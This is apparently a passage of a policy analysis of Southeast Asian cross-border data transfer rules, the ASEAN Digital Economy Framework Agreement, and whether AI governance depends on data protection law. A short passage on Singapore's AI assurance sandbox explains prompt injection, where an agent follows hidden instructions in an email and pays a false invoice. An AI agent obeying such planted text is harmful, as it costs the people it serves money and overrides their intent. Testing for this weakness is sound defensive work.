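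APEC adopted the scheme in 2011, and only its members could join. In April 2022 Singapore and other participants founded the Global CBPR Forum to open the scheme to the rest of the world. According to the National Law Review's *Singapore appointed deputy chair global cross border privacy rules body*, the new framework builds on APEC's privacy principles and is consistent with the core of the OECD's privacy guidelines. The global certificates launched in June 2025, and in March 2026 Singapore added them to the certificates it accepts for transferring data abroad. Hogan Lovells reports that 27 privacy regulators belong to the arrangement for cooperating on enforcement.

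### A payroll file from Malaysia to Singapore

Suppose a factory in Penang sends a payroll file of names, salaries and bank account numbers each month to its parent company in Singapore, which decides everyone's pay. Malaysian law governs the transfer and allows it if the factory takes reasonable precautions and exercises due diligence to ensure that nobody abroad handles the data in a way that would break Malaysian law.

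With the ASEAN clauses, the factory and its parent fill in what the file contains and what the parent may do with it, then sign. The parent promises to keep the data secure and use it only for the agreed purposes. If it breaks these promises, the factory can enforce the contract. The factory still has to make sure the parent can keep them, because a signature alone is weak evidence of due diligence.

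With CBPR, the parent gets certified in Singapore. The factory looks it up in the directory, checks that the certificate is current and covers payroll data, and keeps a record of the check. The factory can rely on an APEC certificate under Malaysia's guidelines, even though Malaysia does not take part in the scheme. The newer global certificate isn't on the guidelines' list of suitable schemes, but the list is open-ended, so a company could reasonably argue that the certificate qualifies. Singapore's recognition of the global certificate doesn't help here because it applies to data leaving Singapore. If the factory used an outside payroll firm that only followed its instructions, that firm would need the processors' certificate instead.

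For one factory and one parent, the contract is probably cheaper. Certification makes more sense for a parent that receives data from many companies, since it can show them all the same certificate. But the certificate is useful only where the sender's country accepts it. A sister factory in Hanoi could not rely on either tool, though it may not need one, since Vietnam's filing rule exempts transfers required to manage employment agreements.

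### Uptake, protection and regulatory freedom

More than a decade after APEC adopted CBPR, only two Southeast Asian countries, Singapore and the Philippines, take part. Because few countries accept the certificate, companies have little reason to pay for it, and with so few companies certified, governments have little reason to join. Malaysia accepts certificates without running the scheme itself, and Thailand also allows certification as a safeguard. This helps Malaysian and Thai companies send data to certified firms elsewhere, but it doesn't let firms in those two countries earn the certificate at home.

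Critics also argue that the scheme protects people less well than some national laws do. The European Union took this view when it recognised Japan's privacy law in 2019, on the condition that Japanese companies not rely on an APEC certificate to pass European data on to a third country. Supporters can reply that the scheme sets a minimum, and that domestic law still applies to a certified company. This is a good reply when data goes to a country with a strong law, but it does little for people whose data goes to a country where the law offers no more than the certificate. Their own governments would be right to ask for extra safeguards.

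Governments also worry about losing the freedom to regulate. A voluntary certificate does little to limit that freedom because a government can stop accepting it. A binding trade agreement is harder to escape, although how much harder depends largely on how its exceptions work. The OECD found provisions on data flows in 12 trade agreements involving ASEAN members, and about two-thirds of these provisions were binding.

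Two of the agreements show how far the exceptions can differ. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which covers ASEAN, China, Japan and others, lets a government restrict data to protect its essential security interests, and other members may not dispute the decision. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, whose members include Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam, allows restrictions only if they go no further than their purpose requires. Its members give up some freedom, but companies get a promise that another government can enforce. Companies get less assurance from the first agreement because a government that cites security keeps nearly all its freedom to restrict data.

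### The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement

ASEAN's members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026, as planned. Cepeda (2026) reports in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that it will enter into force 180 days after signing, which is mid-May 2027. DEFA is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and will replace a 2019 e-commerce agreement whose data flow rules excluded financial services.

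DEFA sets common rules on cross-border data flows but doesn't require every country to move at once. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said that countries that were ready could open data flows in particular sectors together, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security, and that others could join later.

Other details are less certain. In *ASEAN Concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*, a briefing from before the signing, the trade association techUK expected the agreement to ban "unnecessary" localisation and to set up mutual recognition of national data protection laws, loosely modelled on the European system. The text was not public at the time. Liang (2026) reports in *Civil society groups question ASEAN’s digital economy pact* that campaigners were still asking ASEAN in September to release the text and to strengthen safeguards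 for privacy, workers and regulatory autonomy. Daily Tribune's *DEFA* reports that labour groups criticised the lack of transparency again the day after the signing.

If the ban is as techUK expected, its effect will depend mostly on who decides what is unnecessary. Indonesia could keep all five of its strictest measures if each government decides for itself. But if other members can challenge a measure before a panel with the power to rule on it, Indonesia would have to explain why a milder rule, such as a duty to give regulators access to data held abroad, would not be enough.

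TechNode Global reports that ASEAN's digital ministers have also endorsed a separate framework for cloud computing. One of its principles, according to the Asian Business Law Institute (ABLI), is to limit localisation to "narrowly defined exceptions". This is close to Lim's position, but the framework leaves each government to write the exceptions into its own law.

Mutual recognition would also be difficult. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar have little data law to recognise, and Indonesia has a law but no regulator. Cambodia has consulted on a draft law. The OECD understood the draft to prohibit transfers, but Paulger reads the June 2025 version as allowing them with safeguards, consent or the ministry's permission.

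Letting the ready countries go first avoids waiting for the others, but those most likely to be ready are Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, where companies can already send personal data abroad with a suitable contract. DEFA would save those companies some paperwork, while changing far more for Indonesian companies, if Indonesia joins.

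## Why AI governance is said to depend on data rules

DEFA deals with AI as well as data. Hazremi Hamid, who works on AI governance at the ASEAN Secretariat, explained before the signing that the agreement would include the seven principles of ASEAN's AI guide alongside its data flow rules, as Sol Gonzalez reports in *Can ASEAN unify its AI governance?* AI governance means the rules and practices for developing and using AI. People who argue that it depends on data rules may be making any of three claims:

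- AI developers need varied data from several countries.
- Privacy, security and accountability rules for data already govern part of what AI systems do.
- A country without a working data law will struggle to enforce an AI law.

Only the claim about varied data is an argument against localisation, because a government could accept the other two and still keep all its data within its borders.

Eco-Business' *Speaker Profile* lists AI as part of Lim's recent work but does not set out Lim's views on it. The best evidence of Lim's thinking on AI and data is a report with six authors.

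### The 2024 report

Lim wrote *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia* (2024) jointly with Jonathan Gonzalez, Abhineet Kaul, Sarah Lee, Peter Lovelock and Li Xing, all of Access Partnership. The 18-month project also involved the ASEAN Secretariat, the development contractor DAI and USAID, the US government's aid agency.

Between March and November 2023, Access Partnership consulted more than 170 people who worked with AI in companies, governments, universities and non-profits. The report combines their views with published research and the AI policies of 11 countries. It attributes many findings only to "insights" from the consultations, so readers cannot tell how many people held a view or whether they worked for technology companies.

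The authors also searched national AI strategies for words such as "fair", "ethical" and "trustworthy", but cautioned that this was only a rough guide to a government's priorities. They were right to be cautious, because Vietnam's strategy contained almost none of these words, yet the country has had a dedicated AI law in force since 1 March 2026.

The paper groups data protection, privacy and cybersecurity as one of four regulatory challenges for AI, alongside unclear regulation, malicious use and bias. It calls on governments to protect personal data while "enabling the movement of data". It comes closest to Lim's case against localisation when it argues that Indonesia's controls on data storage and transfers hinder the country's own AI plans. But it relies on a 2022 article on an opinion site for this, and gives no example of an AI project that the controls stopped.

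### Where data sits in the benchmark

The assessment has 40 questions on how ready a country is to develop and use AI responsibly. Each is worth up to three points, and the total, converted to a score out of 100, puts the country in one of three tiers: Emerging, Promising or Advanced. Data is the main subject of only four questions, which carry 10% of the marks.

| Question | A country gets full marks if... |
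|---|---|
| 6 | no data or privacy law directly contradicts its efforts to promote AI |
| 28 | the government or companies have measures to protect personal data in AI |
| 31 | guidelines call for diverse and representative data |
| 32 | guidelines on data governance and data sovereignty include minorities and other groups at risk |

None of these requires a data protection law. A country without one gets full marks on question 6, because it has no such law that could create a contradiction. It can also get full marks on question 28 if its companies have adopted their own measures. The authors would presumably have marked such a country down if they had believed that AI governance depends on data law.

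Question 6 could even penalise good privacy law. A ministry promoting medical AI may well see a contradiction in a law that stops hospitals from giving patient records to AI developers without consent, but patients may think the law is working as intended.

Data is also a small part of the recommendations. The authors advise countries in the lowest tier to write an AI strategy, set up a coordinating body, fund both, train people and improve internet connections. They don't recommend that any tier adopt a data protection law or allow freer data transfers, although they want governments to align their AI plans with DEFA. Their main request about data is for policies that favour diverse and representative data. The ASEAN Secretariat was a partner in the project, which may have made the authors reluctant to tell ASEAN members to change their laws.

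### Varied data and sovereign AI

*Responsible AI in Southeast Asia* gives good reasons to want more varied data. Developers train most AI systems on Western, English-language data, and rural people who speak other languages rarely appear in it. Brunei has little data of its own because its population is small. Start-ups in Myanmar have trouble collecting local weather and farming data, and trouble training models in local languages.

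Most of this is an argument for local data. An app that advises farmers in Myanmar needs records from fields in Myanmar, and freer transfers from Singapore would not supply them. Brunei is a better example of why AI might need data from several countries, since the country can't produce enough data alone.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, argued for data flows more directly in Jakarta on 17 June 2026. In *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Economic Summit*, Teo (2026) called data "the lifeblood of AI" and named data policies as the first of two pitfalls for the region. A business with customers and suppliers in several countries may need to see all its dealings together to plan well. Small companies are the least able to handle the work of complying with onerous restrictions. Teo accepted restrictions that protect personal data,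 sensitive data or national security, which is close to Lim's idea of putting the biggest padlock on the most important data.

Teo gave no figures, and a company may need a combined view of its customers even if it is not training an AI model. Singapore also has an interest in its neighbours letting data out, because it is a small country that many companies use as a regional base.

Supporters of "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls, argue instead that control of local data helps a country build models for its own languages. If foreign companies can freely copy Indonesian text and speech, they can train on it first with far more computing power, and Indonesian developers lose one of their few advantages. The finding that most training data is Western and English supports this argument, since it suggests that foreign developers have not served the region's languages well.

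A defender of data flows can reply that copying data does not use it up, so Indonesian developers can still train on an archive in Jakarta after a copy has gone to Singapore. Developers working on Malay or Indonesian also have reason to want text from both Indonesia and the countries where Malay is spoken (Malaysia, Brunei and Singapore), because the two languages are closely related. Teo's example of shared work is SEA-LION, an open-source model for Southeast Asian languages with over 200,000 downloads. That figure shows interest in the model but does not measure how well it handles any particular language.

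This reply does not fully address bargaining power, because a government can't easily charge for a valuable archive after letting it leave the country. A government could instead license the archive for a fee before any copy leaves, which would protect its bargaining position without a rule that also covers hotel bookings and payroll files.

The other pitfall Teo described was a narrow reading of sovereignty, in which a country tries to own every layer of AI, from chips to applications. Teo called sovereignty a legitimate concern and suggested that countries aim to use and govern AI for the public good, choose their own suppliers and partners, and build up local research and business. This is a sensible answer to a government that wants its own chip industry, but a weaker one to a government that only wants control of its language data.

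Lim and the co-authors also criticise the region's governments for leaving indigenous people's rights over their own data out of AI policy. These rights differ from state control over data, since storing a community's recordings in the national capital would not give the community any say over who trains AI on them.

### Personal data in training

Easier transfers can also put more personal data into AI training. Suppose the Singapore parent that receives the Penang factory's payroll file uses it to train a model that predicts salaries. Even if the parent later deleted the file, the model might still reproduce details from it. Singapore's privacy regulator consulted until 1 July 2026 on guidelines for personal data in generative AI. Digital Watch's *Singapore consults on personal data rules for generative AI* reports that the draft recognises how hard it is to remove specific information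 from a trained model.

The factory can forbid training in its contract, for example by leaving it out of the agreed purposes in the ASEAN clauses. It can also mask names and account numbers before it sends the file. Singapore has published a guide to help businesses adopt privacy-enhancing technologies, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). The factory has to take these precautions before the training, since a regulator who discovers a breach afterwards may not be able to undo it.

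### What data law covers and what it misses

Data law governs part of what AI systems do. Singapore's draft guidelines set out duties for companies that provide models, companies that build systems on them and organisations that use those systems. The duties include protecting personal data, limiting how long it is kept and using it only for proper purposes. Companies already give some of this work to their privacy staff. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held a workshop on AI governance in July 2025 for about 200 people, including data protection officers and chief technology officers.

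*Responsible AI in Southeast Asia* partly supports this claim. It treats privacy and security as necessary for trust in AI, and notes that privacy and data governance is one of the seven principles in the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which ASEAN published the same month. Under that principle, organisations should set rules on who can access data and when. The other six principles are transparency, fairness, safety, human-centricity, accountability and reliability. The guide is voluntary, so it adds no legal duties to those in national law.

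Two of the paper's examples show the uses and limits of data law. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined personal data from several databases to look for welfare fraud, and a court stopped it in 2020 because it violated the right to private life. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool after it showed a bias against women. Amazon could have collected and stored every job application lawfully and still had a biased tool. To find the bias, somebody had to examine which applicants the tool rated higher.

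Singapore has separate arrangements for that kind of testing. According to Baker McKenzie, the country's Global AI Assurance Sandbox tests AI systems in real use, and it expanded in 2025 to cover AI agents and risks such as data leakage and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the system will read, such as an email. A company's AI agent that follows them might pay a false invoice, and the company would lose money even if nobody misused any personal data.

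Data law also does not always settle who is responsible for harm. Lim and co-authors point out that it is unclear who is liable if an AI-powered robot malfunctions during surgery and injures the patient. The duties in Singapore's draft guidelines would help if the hospital leaked the patient's records, but not if the robot injured the patient. Vietnam's AI law sorts systems by risk and gives separate duties to those who develop, supply and use them. Vietnam already had extensive data rules when it passed this law, which suggests its legislators did not think those rules were enough.

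Existing laws other than data law also apply to AI. Teo gave the example of employment law, which may already cover discrimination caused by a faulty AI tool, while election law may need updating for AI-generated material.

Defenders of the data-first view can reply that nobody proposes to govern AI by data law alone. They can also fairly argue that good records of training data would help investigators trace the cause of a fault, such as why a recruiting tool favours men, and that a company that has never kept such records can't produce them on demand. But testers can find faults without these records. They can learn that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice by asking it for some.

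### Countries without working data law

Hamid told Sol Gonzalez that only eight ASEAN members have data protection laws, and that a failure in one country can spread through the region's connected digital economy. Companies and even governments can exploit the weakest rules. Hamid also warned that a lack of data protection law may undermine citizens' trust in AI.

The count probably makes the region look better prepared than it is, because the laws in Indonesia and Brunei are still incomplete in practice. However, Hamid was warning about gaps between countries and did not argue that an AI law fails without a data law.

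That stronger claim is plausible. A data regulator learns to handle complaints, demand records from companies and impose fines, all of which an AI regulator needs to do. A country that has never done this for privacy would have to learn it while also dealing with a harder technology.

Weak government agencies could explain why both AI law and data law go unenforced. *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia* found that the region's governments have more trouble carrying out AI policies than designing them, because agencies lack money, authority or a clear mandate, or work against one another. The paper does not argue that AI law needs data law. Passing a privacy statute will not give a ministry the inspectors it needs to enforce that law or an AI law.

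Myanmar's privacy rules are spread over several laws, it has no data protection agency, and the authorities have suspended parts of the law that protects citizens' privacy. The paper cites Human Rights Watch's concern about AI cameras there that can scan faces and number plates. A better data protection law would offer little protection against these cameras if the government could suspend that law too.

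Vietnam's experience can't show whether data law has to come before AI rules, because the country had data rules and a powerful ministry to enforce them before its AI law took effect. The AI law has been in force for only nine months. Cambodia may be a better test. When the 2024 report came out, its government was planning a committee of several ministries to oversee new AI rules, and it has since consulted on a draft data protection law. If Cambodia brings in binding AI rules before a data protection law and enforces them, the claim that data law has to come first will be hard to defend.
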